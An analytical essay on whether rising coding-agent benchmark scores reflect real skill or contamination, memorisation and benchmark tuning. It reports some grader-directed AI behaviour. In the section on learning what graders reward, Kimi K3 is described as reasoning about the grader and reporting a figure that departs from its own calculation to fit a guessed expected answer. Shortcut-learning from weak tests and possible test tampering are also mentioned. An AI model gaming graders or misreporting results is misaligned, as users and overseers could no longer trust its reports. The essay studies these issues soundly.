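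The error rates may not be constant, and Yao and colleagues' results suggest that f is higher than 8% for newer models. But their audit doesn't cover overly strict tests, so GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected score of 36.4% on Pro is probably too low. OpenAI's reviews suggest that about 23% of Pro's tasks are unfairly hard. If GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of those tasks correctly but the tests rejected every solution, its true rate would be close to 60%. Its original score, 51.4%, lies between these two figures.

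### Scores above the ceiling

With Datacurve's numbers, the formula above also gives an impossible result, since an agent that scored 80.3% on Pro would really have solved 108% of the tasks.

OpenAI's audits create the same puzzle. If no agent could fairly pass the 82 flawed tasks in Verified, the highest possible score without inside information would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. On Pro, the 170 to 180 unfairly hard tasks would put the limit between 75% and 77%. (Low-coverage tests don't count here, since they make tasks easier to pass.)

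When OpenAI published its first audit, the best score on Verified was 80.9%, below this limit. Scores in R&D World's table and on Vals AI's leaderboard are now well above it. The last column assumes that every task the agent failed was flawed, so it gives the smallest number of flawed tasks the agent could have passed.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Tasks failed | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
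| Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 of 82 |
| Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 22 | about 60 of 82 |
| Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 19 | 63 of 82 |
| Verified | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 15 | 67 of 82 |
| Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | 144 | 26 to 36 of about 170 to 180 |

A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, did similar arithmetic after an earlier Anthropic model scored 93.9%, and asked whether OpenAI's sample was unrepresentative or Anthropic was getting its answers through "shady means". There are several less dramatic possibilities, including that the model had memorized answers.

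Memory raises scores most on tasks with overly strict tests. Models rarely pass these tasks without it (p′ in the earlier formula c(q − p′) is close to zero), so almost every time a model remembers the required name, it passes a task it would otherwise have failed.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including the one that requires `edit_only`. These tasks are worth 6.2 points on Verified. OpenAI published the model's reasoning only for the `edit_only` task, so memory may not explain all 31 solutions. Even if it does, Claude Opus 5 must have passed more than twice as many flawed tasks.

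Luck could account for some of the passes. The file that needs `get_annotation` also has a function called `get_visibility`, so a programmer following the same pattern might guess the right name. But Opus 5 passed 67 of the 82 tasks, about four in five. With an even chance on each task, it would have passed about 41, and reaching 67 would be practically impossible. Opus 5 must therefore have been remembering the details or working them out from the code in many of the tasks.

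Many of the flawed tasks may be more solvable than they looked. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which could include some that it solved in half of its runs. A more thorough agent might also do more than the issue asks. In the SymPy task, it could test `nthroot_mod` on other inputs, then find and fix the two unreported problems. SWE-bench's developers may also have fixed some of the faults, since Epoch AI notes that they have repaired many unreliable test environments over time.

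The available evidence doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. On Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, just under the limit, when Cursor closed the test environment, so finding published fixes could account for the excess. On Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.5% in Yao and colleagues' runs and 96.2% in Vals AI's, with the same minimal harness. The model presumably had the same memories both times, so memory alone doesn't guarantee a score above the limit. Yao and colleagues used medium reasoning effort, and more reasoning could help a model work out a hidden requirement or recall one.

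Researchers could separate the two fairly simply by changing the names that the strict tests require and stating the new names in the task descriptions. An agent able to write the feature would then have the names it needed to pass, and remembering `edit_only` would not help. If the newest models still passed these tasks, memory of the original names would not be the reason.

The size of the puzzle also depends on which error rate is right. If Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10% is right, the limit for Verified is 90% to 95%, and Opus 5 needed to pass only 10 to 35 faulty tasks to reach its score. Epoch AI has since become more critical of the benchmark, rating it "Flawed" in September 2026, although its page still cites the old estimate.

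Suppose all 82 tasks are flawed, as OpenAI says, and Opus 5 passed the ones it did only because it had inside information. Those passes would account for 13 to 16 points of its score, depending on how many of its 15 failures were on flawed tasks. Opus 5 scored 64 points more than GPT-4o did in August 2024. Even if GPT-4o passed none of the flawed tasks, Opus 5's passes on them would explain at most about a quarter of that rise.

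## Tuning to a known benchmark

An agent that has learned what a certain kind of test tends to check has an advantage on such tests, even if it has never seen the answers. Developers can give a model this advantage, deliberately or not, by trying many versions and publishing the best score, by training on tasks that resemble the benchmark's, or by rewarding whatever automatic graders tend to score highly. This is called benchmark tuning, or informally "benchmaxxing". Unlike training contamination, it doesn't involve training on the benchmark's own test items.

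Contamination and tuning also leave different traces. A contaminated model may recite an answer that wasn't in its prompt, which a model that was only tuned can't do because it hasn't memorized the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* therefore treats a high score that drops on changed or new tasks as typical of tuning. But a drop is weak evidence of tuning by itself, because a model that memorized the old answers will also do worse on changed tasks, and any model will do worse if the new tasks are harder.

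### Picking the best score

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of an agent with different prompts or tools, and each version would pass 80% of tasks like Verified's in the long run. Verified has only 500 tasks, so some versions will score higher than others by luck. If the results are independent, the typical size of this luck (the standard error) is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The team's best version would therefore score about 83.3%, which is 3.3 points too high.

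Trying many more versions inflates the best score only slightly more. The best of 1,000 would look 5.8 points too good, and even the best of a million less than 9.

The real figures are smaller because all the versions attempt the same tasks. If the 500 tasks happen to be easy, every version's score goes up, so no version gains an advantage over the others. Suppose every version passes 350 of the tasks, fails 50, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100. Each version still averages 80%, but its score varies by chance only on those 100 tasks. The standard error falls to 1 point, and the best of 20 versions scores about 1.9 points too high.

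Selection also affected the older scores. Even if the results were independent, choosing the best of 20 would add about 3.9 points to a score near GPT-4o's 33.2% but only 1.4 points to one near Claude Opus 5's 97.0%, because scores vary less by chance near 100%. If both developers had done this, the published scores would slightly understate the rise. Choosing the best result can't produce an increase of tens of points on a benchmark of this size.

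Picking the best of several versions of an agent inflates its score more on small benchmarks. The version of DeepSWE that Yao and colleagues used has 113 tasks. If 20 versions of an agent each had a true success rate of 80% and their results were independent, the best score would be about 7 points too high, enough to change a ranking.

This arithmetic doesn't cover a team that reads the failed runs and fixes them one at a time. An engineer might notice that an agent repeatedly fails to update a settings file, and add a reminder to its prompt. Some reminders will help on other software, but others will help on only one task. There is no fixed limit to how much these task-specific reminders can raise the score, since a long enough prompt could contain all the answers.

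The usual protection is to keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for scoring. *AgentSWE* (2026) does this in a benchmark where coding agents build or improve other agents. The coding agent gets a written requirement, a starting version and some practice cases, and graders then test what it delivers on cases it hasn't seen. On Verified, however, developers can tune on the same 500 tasks that produce the published score.

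### Training on similar tasks

A developer can also generate thousands of new tasks in the style of a benchmark and train a model on them. The model might become a better programmer, or it might only improve at that style of test. Testing it on other kinds of work helps to show which happened.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, did this with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. They used another model to generate 13,565 command-line tasks similar to those in Terminal-Bench, then searched for 13-word sequences that their task descriptions shared with the benchmark's and found none. They trained Qwen on these tasks with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and is rewarded for successful ones. All the scores in this table come from their own harness:

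| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5% | 29.6% | 9.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench Lite | 49.4% | 65.6% | 16.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.2% | 55.3% | 9.1 points |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.2% | 93.3% | 21.1 points |

Practice on one kind of task clearly helped the model with other kinds. It gained as much on SWE-bench Verified as on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though nobody had trained it in this experiment to fix GitHub issues. Its mathematics score also rose, partly because it learned to use the command line for geometry problems.

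Training on GitHub-style tasks also improved performance on command-line tasks. Ivison and colleagues trained the same starting model on SWE-Smith, a dataset built for SWE-bench-style work, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 6.8 points to 27.3%, compared with a gain of 9.1 points from training on command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench Lite, the gains were 10.8 and 16.2 points, respectively. By this rough measure, a quarter to a third of the improvement from command-line training depended on practising the same kind of task, and even that part might reflect better training data rather than a closer resemblance to the benchmark.

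Training on data that resembled the test did not always help. Training on SWE-Smith led to a higher score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than training on eight of the 11 command-line datasets from other teams, and one of those datasets lowered the model's score to 15.9%.

The gain also depended on the harness. On Terminal-Bench Lite, the trained model improved by 16.2 points in the harness it was trained in, but by 13.7, 12.9 and 8.2 points in three others. So between half and 85% of the improvement carried over to a different harness. The rest helps only people who run the model in the original harness or a very similar one.

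These results also include a small selection effect. Ivison and colleagues saved the model at five points during training and reported the version that scored best on Terminal-Bench Lite. If the five had been equally good, picking the top scorer would have added about 2.3 points by chance, so selection doesn't explain most of the 16.2 points.

No sharp line separates this sort of practice from ordinary learning. A student who works through old exam papers learns both the subject and the examiners' habits. A reasonable rule is to count the part of a gain that carries over to different work of similar difficulty as skill, and the rest as tuning. By that rule the Qwen model mostly gained skill, although many people would call its training benchmaxxing.

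This result may not hold for stronger models, however, because a small model has more room to improve. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same tasks, its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 went from 43.6% to 43.9%, which is within the margin of error. They think this is because it was already much better than the small model. The models at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboards are stronger still, and nobody outside the companies that built them can run this comparison on them.

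### Learning what graders reward

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, including bad work. Before training, Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check their generated tasks. It flagged 76.4% of them for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer in the starting files. It then rewrote the faulty tasks.

The model trained on the repaired tasks scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the originals. Ivison and colleagues suspect that weak tests in the original tasks had encouraged shortcuts. If so, learning those shortcuts lowered the model's score on this benchmark, presumably because Terminal-Bench's tests caught them. The same shortcuts would raise a score on a benchmark whose tests have the same gaps, such as SWE-bench Pro, where many tests have low coverage.

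Some models write about how they will be graded. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that Kimi K3 mentioned a grader, a reference solution or how the test was made in about 61% of 2,544 runs on biology tasks. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, between 10% and 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

To test whether the tasks' wording was responsible, LatchBio compared two versions of a biosecurity test. In the first, it asked the model to put its answer in a file named `eval_answer.json`, which makes it obvious that this is a test. In the second, it removed every mention of evaluation and grading and asked the model to create a file called `finished.txt` when it was done. Kimi's reasoning discussed being evaluated in 26% of runs with the first version and 29% with the second. It included speculation about what "the grader" would check even when nothing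 had referred to one.

In another biology task, Kimi's calculation ranked one DNA pattern first, with a score of 17.49. Kimi instead reported 17.45, to stay consistent with its guess about which pattern the task's designer had in mind. A researcher who relied on that answer would get the guess rather than the result of the analysis.

One would expect this behaviour from a model trained to satisfy automatic graders, but the evidence is only suggestive. LatchBio found the runs by searching for phrases, and it acknowledges that this method would miss a model that thinks about graders without writing it down. The version without grading language also still looked like a test. In one run, Kimi correctly inferred from the instruction about `finished.txt` that it was in an evaluation.

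Reasoning about the evaluation did not raise Kimi's scores on these tasks. Runs in which it did so tended to score lower and used about four times as much text. Perhaps harder questions made it speculate more, so the speculation may not have caused the failures. However, LatchBio found that Kimi performed roughly like Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of LatchBio's biology benchmarks, even though its coding scores were comparable to those of much newer models. That could mean its developer, Moonshot, tuned it to coding benchmarks, or just that it is better at coding than at biology.

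The blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds it very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly and bad at working out what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, not backed by measurement.

### New tests for old benchmarks

Worries about tuning are much older than coding agents. For years, researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to compare image-recognition models. So many teams had developed their models against the same test images that some people doubted whether the progress was real. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new set of images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

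Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the ranking of the models barely changed, and a model that was one point better on the old images was slightly more than one point better on the new ones. If tuning had produced the progress, the most recent and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were a little harder. Accuracy on the old images overstated how well a model would do on new ones, but the improvement from one model to the next was real.

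Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They created GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the style of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. To make sure the new problems weren't harder, they compared the two sets on the number of solution steps and on how often people solved the problems.

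Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Most of the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems also tended to drop more, so training contamination, rather than tuning, probably caused part of the decline.

Both results are reassuring about the strongest models, but agents trained by reinforcement learning might not follow the same pattern. An ImageNet researcher learned one number from each experiment and then decided what to try next. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained directly on the feedback and receives far more of it. Ivison and colleagues' settings imply at least 128,000 graded attempts in a single run of 500 training steps, on a small academic budget. That gives a model many chances to learn what a certain type of grader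 will accept.

Agents can also do things that an image classifier can't. The kind of training that taught Poolside's agent to look up published fixes could teach an agent subtler habits that help on only one benchmark.

### Changing familiar coding tasks

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (2026) built MaxxBench, a direct test of whether coding agents are tuned to a known benchmark. They took 89 tasks from DeepSWE and made small changes to what each task required or to the code it started from, such as requiring lowercase file names. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match. These changes shouldn't much affect an agent that has learned to fix software, but an agent that has learned the particular tasks may still solve the original version.

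*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Lo and Lo found many agents scored much lower on changed tasks than on the originals. Qin and colleagues then repeated the comparison for two models, using the same harness for both sets of tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 18% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 19% |

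Each model attempted the original tasks four times and the changed ones twice. If the attempts are independent, the margin of error on each drop is about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops.

It is less clear that tuning caused the drops. Qin and colleagues report no check that the changed tasks are as easy as the originals, although Zhang and colleagues made such a check for GSM1k. Even a trivial extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. An agent that solved the main problem as often as before but missed the new requirement 18% or 19% of the time would show the same drop in score. That would still be a weakness, since programmers need agents to follow instructions, but it would not show whether the original scores were inflated.

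The two models lose almost the same share of their passes, which also points towards difficulty as the main cause. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows signs of having trained on Terminal-Bench's hidden rules, while Qin and colleagues found little leakage in an earlier DeepSeek base model. If tuning or contamination were the main cause, one might expect Kimi to lose a much larger share.

Running models released before DeepSWE on both sets of tasks would largely settle this, because their developers can't have tuned them to tasks that didn't exist. If these models also lost about 18% of their passes, the changed tasks must be harder. If they lost almost nothing, tuning or contamination would be the likely reason for the newer models' losses.

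The same difficulty is more obvious in a comparison of two versions of FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, replaced the earlier version with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) and published six models' scores on both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
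| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

Scores were bound to drop somewhat on the new version, because its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average and its grading is stricter. But the drops were uneven, widening the gap between the best and worst models from under 8 points to almost 22. Tuning to the old version could explain the wider gap, but so could a real difference in ability that only harder tasks reveal.

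SWE-2 is the most suspicious case, since it fell from third place to last while the other five models kept their order. But the four models below the top two were within 3 points of one another on the old version, so small changes in score could reorder them. The two leading models lost the least, as the best models did on ImageNet, which makes it unlikely that tuning alone explains their lead.

MaxxBench allows a rough estimate of how much tuning could have contributed to the rise in SWE-bench scores. If the entire drop was due to tuning, and tuning accounts for the same 19% of Claude Opus 5's passes on Verified, then without tuning its score there would fall from 97.0% to about 79%. That is still about 45 points above GPT-4o's score in August 2024. Assuming GPT-4o's developers did no tuning, tuning would explain a little over a quarter of the rise.

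That share could be too high, because the changed tasks may be harder and GPT-4o's score may also have benefited from tuning. It could be too low, because developers have had much longer to tune to Verified than to DeepSWE. It may overlap with the losses that Chen and colleagues measured by disguising repositories, so adding the two estimates could count part of the inflation twice.

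## Results on new and private coding tasks

If leaked answers explain the rising scores, newer models should lose most of their lead over older ones on tasks whose answers were not in any of the models' training data. Benchmark makers can get such tasks by collecting GitHub issues that programmers fixed after the models' training cutoffs, having engineers write new tasks, or using code that its owner has never published.

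| Design | Example | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks published after training | SWE-rebench | Memorizing the fix | Finding the fix online, familiarity with the repository, tuning |
| Tasks written from scratch | DeepSWE | Memorizing the fix or finding it online, until someone publishes the solutions | Familiarity with the repository, tuning |
| Unpublished tasks | SWE-bench Pro's commercial set | Memorizing the fix, finding it online, familiarity with the repository | Tuning to similar tasks, faults that outsiders can't check |

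A fair test of progress compares an older and a newer model in the same harness, on the same tasks, which neither could have trained on. If the newer model does better, memorized answers can't be the reason. Most comparisons that people cite violate at least one of these conditions.

### Why a lower score on a new benchmark proves little

The best models of mid-2025 solved about 75% of SWE-bench Verified, but the best early score on SWE-bench Pro was GPT-5's 23.3%. Pro's tasks are harder, so the difference of about 50 points can't all be attributed to contamination inflating Verified scores. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark that reuses tasks from both, describes Pro's tasks as "more difficult and longer-horizon".

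Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of getting a small fix right, and a larger task requires three such fixes. Its chance of completing the larger task is

0.75³ ≈ 0.42

GPT-5 scored 41.8% on Pro with more reasoning effort and looser limits, so the original test settings caused about 18 points of the fall. The close match with this score is a coincidence, but it shows that longer tasks could explain the rest of the fall without any contamination.

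VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* makes a similar comparison with a newer benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 39% on Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. VentureBeat takes this as a sign that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier, possibly contaminated tests. But DeepSWE's reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 on Pro, according to Datacurve, and a small model may be unable to sustain work on tasks that long.

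GPT-5.5, by contrast, scored higher on DeepSWE (70%) than on Pro (58.6%). The instructions may be part of the reason. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), an engineer at Datacurve, points out that Pro's prompt tells agents that someone else has handled the tests and that they don't need to write any. In the runs his team examined, this discouraged even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from checking their own work. DeepSWE's prompt doesn't specify whether agents should write tests.

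### New GitHub issues every month

SWE-rebench, a benchmark from the cloud company Nebius, is the best-known source of fresh tasks. Nebius collects pairs of GitHub issues and pull requests that appeared after models' training cutoffs, filters them for quality and difficulty, and packages each one with a working test environment. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that the benchmark had 860 Python tasks, sorted by month, by June 2026. Nebius says in *SWE-rebench* that it uses one fixed harness for all models and tracks possible contamination by comparing task dates with model release dates. SWE-bench-Live also keeps adding recent issues.

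The January 2026 set has 48 tasks from pull requests that programmers opened that month. The next table compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on Verified from a February run in which every model got only a command line. The Verified scores come from gu-log's blog post *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). The January scores come from Wizwand's collection of results, *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, except Opus 4.6's, which comes from the news site AI-Radar.

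| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 47.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 37.9% |

Every model scored 21 to 33 points lower on the fresh January tasks, but the February results make it hard to blame contamination for the drop. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on the February set, and GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort scored 64.4%. Both scores were 13 to 14 points higher than in January, although neither model had changed.

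The test had changed. According to the website AI Productivity, February's 57 tasks were different, and Nebius also replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on how much text an agent can hold in memory, and removed worked demonstrations from the prompt. If such changes can raise the same model's score by 13 points in a month, a gap of 20 or 30 points between two benchmarks is weak evidence of leaked answers.

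Comparing models on the same month's tasks avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.5 on Verified but 7.9 points higher on the January tasks. The newer model's advantage appeared only on tasks that neither could have memorized, which is the opposite of what a sceptic would predict. Opus 4.5 also had the largest drop between the two benchmarks. If exposure inflated Opus 4.5's Verified score more than Opus 4.6's, Verified would understate the real progress between them.

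This evidence is weak, though, because 7.9 points on 48 tasks is fewer than four tasks. Wizwand lists standard errors of about one point for these scores, but errors that small can only reflect variation between repeated runs and leave out the chance involved in which 48 issues appeared that month.

Other pairs of models show little or no improvement. GLM-5 beat its predecessor, GLM-4.7, by 0.8 points in January. In February, GPT-5.4 scored 1.6 points below GPT-5.2 at the same reasoning effort, a difference of about one task. Models that all score about 80% on the older benchmark span nearly six points on the February set. AI Productivity argues that this gap shows how some of them got their scores, but it amounts to three or four tasks.

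LiveCodeBench, from 2024, is an older form of this test. It uses problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so researchers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems that the contest site LeetCode published after the model's release, which suggests that it had trained on earlier ones.

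This method tests the same model on different tasks, so a drop in its score caused by harder problems could be mistaken for a sign of contamination. A drop is better evidence of contamination if it starts at the model's training cutoff and models with other cutoffs don't show a drop at the same date.

### DeepSWE's original tasks

DeepSWE comes closer than the monthly sets to a fair test of progress. It has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source repositories and five programming languages. Engineers write the tasks from scratch and don't submit the solutions to the projects, so there is no merged fix to memorize or look up. Agents have no internet access, and each configuration attempts every task four times in the same simple harness, according to Epoch AI. Hand-written tests check what the code does rather than how the agent wrote it.

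Shi reports that many of the task writers maintain the projects their tasks come from or are core contributors to them. Most repositories supply only one task, so detailed knowledge of a few famous projects helps less than it does on Verified, though a model may still know many of the 91 repositories.

When Datacurve released the benchmark in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, GPT-5.4 scored 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%. The version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI serves to customers has an identifier dated April 23, 2026, about a month before the tasks became public. GPT-5.4 is older, so the 14-point gap between the two models can't come from memorized answers.

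In June, Datacurve corrected some of its first scores. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) explains that the company removed unreliable tests and fixed tasks whose outside libraries had changed. Datacurve also deleted later changes from the repositories' history and moved grading to a clean copy, so that an agent could no longer tamper with the tests. To check whether the old setup had leaked answers, it searched the original projects for code similar to its solutions and found none as of June 5.

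| Model and reasoning effort | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 70% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 56% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 32% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 28% | 37% |

Gemini gained nine points, but GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 hardly moved, going from 14 points to 15. Version 1.1 also added Claude Fable 5, which scored 70%, 11 points more than Opus 4.8. (A US government directive suspended access to Fable 5 partway through, so 73 of its 2,260 attempts are missing.)

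Some kinds of inflation could still affect DeepSWE scores. Datacurve's main business is producing data for training coding agents, so a developer that buys such data might do well because its model was trained on similar tasks. The tests are also less reliable than their design suggests, since Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing runs.

### Why later DeepSWE scores are weaker evidence

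Anyone can now download DeepSWE's tasks, tests and reference solutions, according to its page on Harbor, a platform for running benchmarks. The answers may therefore be in the training data of models that finished training after May 2026.

LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which tracks published scores, separates Datacurve's runs from those developers report. In Datacurve's September results, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Kimi K3 68.5%. Meta reports the highest score listed, 79.0%, for its own model, Muse Wonder.

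GPT-6 Astra scored only seven points higher than GPT-5.5, but two other lines of models improved much more. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored twice as high as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in June, although at a higher reasoning setting. Kimi K3 scored 68.5%, compared with 31% for Kimi K2.7 Code. These models may have caught up with the leaders through better training, or they may have trained on the published solutions. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

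In the MaxxBench experiment, Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 19% of its passes on altered DeepSWE tasks, which gives some idea of how much exposure could affect scores. If Kimi K3 lost the same share, it would score about 55%, still 24 points above K2.7 Code.

### Bigger gains on a less famous project

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) compared successive models on 199 tasks in a single project, Scorch, which extends the popular machine-learning library PyTorch to work efficiently with arrays that are mostly zeros. Most of the tasks ask for a new feature, which often requires coordinated changes across several parts of the code.

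| Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6: 42.7% | Claude Opus 4.7: 64.8% | 22.1 points |
| GPT-5.4: 38.7% | GPT-5.5: 58.8% | 20.1 points |

With 199 tasks, each of these gains is more than four standard errors from zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. Each model ran in its developer's harness, but the two models in each pair used the same kind of harness.

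Agents write their own tests for the new feature, so an agent could pass with an incomplete feature and a lenient test. The project's existing tests, which its developers wrote, must also pass. Opus 4.6 broke at least one of these existing tests in 27% of its runs, and Opus 4.7 did in 16%. Writing lenient tests for the new feature couldn't have produced that improvement.

A later pair of models shows a similar gain, but the tasks' exposure is harder to judge. In a July 2026 update to Senior SWE-Bench, the data company Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 passed the tests on 62.1% of tasks, a 40% relative improvement over Opus 4.8. That implies Opus 4.8 passed about 44%, so the gain is roughly 18 points.

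### Code that only its owner has seen

Private tasks give the strongest protection against contamination, because a model can't memorize a repository that was never public. They are also the hardest to check, because outsiders need the owner's permission to see them. Scale AI owns the 276 tasks in Pro's commercial set, and it alone decides who can run a model on them or inspect the tests. If these tasks have faults like those OpenAI found in Pro's public set, outsiders can't find them. Testing a closed model also means sending the tasks to its developer, so they stay private only if the developer doesn't keep and train on them.

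The German company evolutionID built a smaller private set from its own software. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, describes 179 tasks from four of the company's production codebases, such as systems for access control and booking, plus 77 contest problems. Every contest problem appeared after March 2, 2026, 30 days after the latest training cutoff among the models in the study.

In a single attempt at each of the 256 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 58.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 54.3%. The two models had the same result on 91% of the tasks. On the rest, GPT-5.5 alone passed 17 and Opus 4.8 alone passed seven. If the models were equally capable, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

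Opus 4.8's score is far below the 88.6% it reached on Verified, but the drop has other possible causes. Arjmandi stopped each attempt after 20 minutes, and about 30 of the company's tasks have tests that require exact internal names. He didn't test whether the models could recite the marker strings hidden in the tasks, so he limits his claim to what the private code and documented cutoff dates can establish.

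Arjmandi was measuring the effect of harnesses rather than progress, so he didn't include two generations of models from the same developer. His main finding was that on 80 of the tasks, switching from the developer's own harness to a neutral one changed each model's average score by only 1.25 points. But the harness mattered more on some kinds of task. Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower in its own harness on the company's code and 23.7 points higher on contest problems.

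ByteDance holds a third private set, CropEnterprise. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built from records of programmers working with coding agents inside a company. A language model turned each piece of work into a task description and tests, and the original programmers endorsed more than 94% of the descriptions and other material they reviewed.

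The same team released 242 tasks from public projects, and the best of 12 combinations of model and harness solved 39.3% of them. When an agent attempted one of these tasks three times, the results differed 22.8% of the time. Small private sets will therefore need repeated runs before anyone can trust a difference of a few points.

Private and original tasks cast doubt on rankings of different developers' models. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual even when agents couldn't look up published fixes. GPT-5.5 led by eight points on DeepSWE and was slightly ahead on evolutionID's tasks. But Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by six points on TensorBench, so neither company leads consistently on the new tasks.

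### Old findings and unfamiliar languages

Evidence from outside ordinary software work also suggests limits to what agents can do from memory. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) asked agents to rediscover results from published machine-learning papers. For example, an agent might be asked how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in its prompt, and then have to design experiments, run them and draw a conclusion. An agent that remembered the paper would already know that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

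The researchers compared results across models' knowledge cutoffs and found "no strong evidence of systematic contamination". Even the best agents scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of their claims were right with how many of the paper's findings they recovered. Having read about a result evidently didn't guarantee that an agent would reproduce it. But the core benchmark has only 30 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate advantage from memory, and the researchers tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rather than the latest ones.

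*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents in four deliberately strange languages, which made familiar code much less useful. One of them, Brainfuck, has only a handful of one-character commands. The problems were easy, such as sorting a list of numbers, and earlier models had solved nearly all of them in Python or JavaScript.

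| Agent | Verified | Average over four unfamiliar languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The two strongest agents succeeded by avoiding writing directly in the unusual languages where they could. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program by hand and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program about 13 times as long, which passed all of them. When Sharma and colleagues banned this approach, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Their success therefore depended more on finding a workable method than on remembering Brainfuck code.

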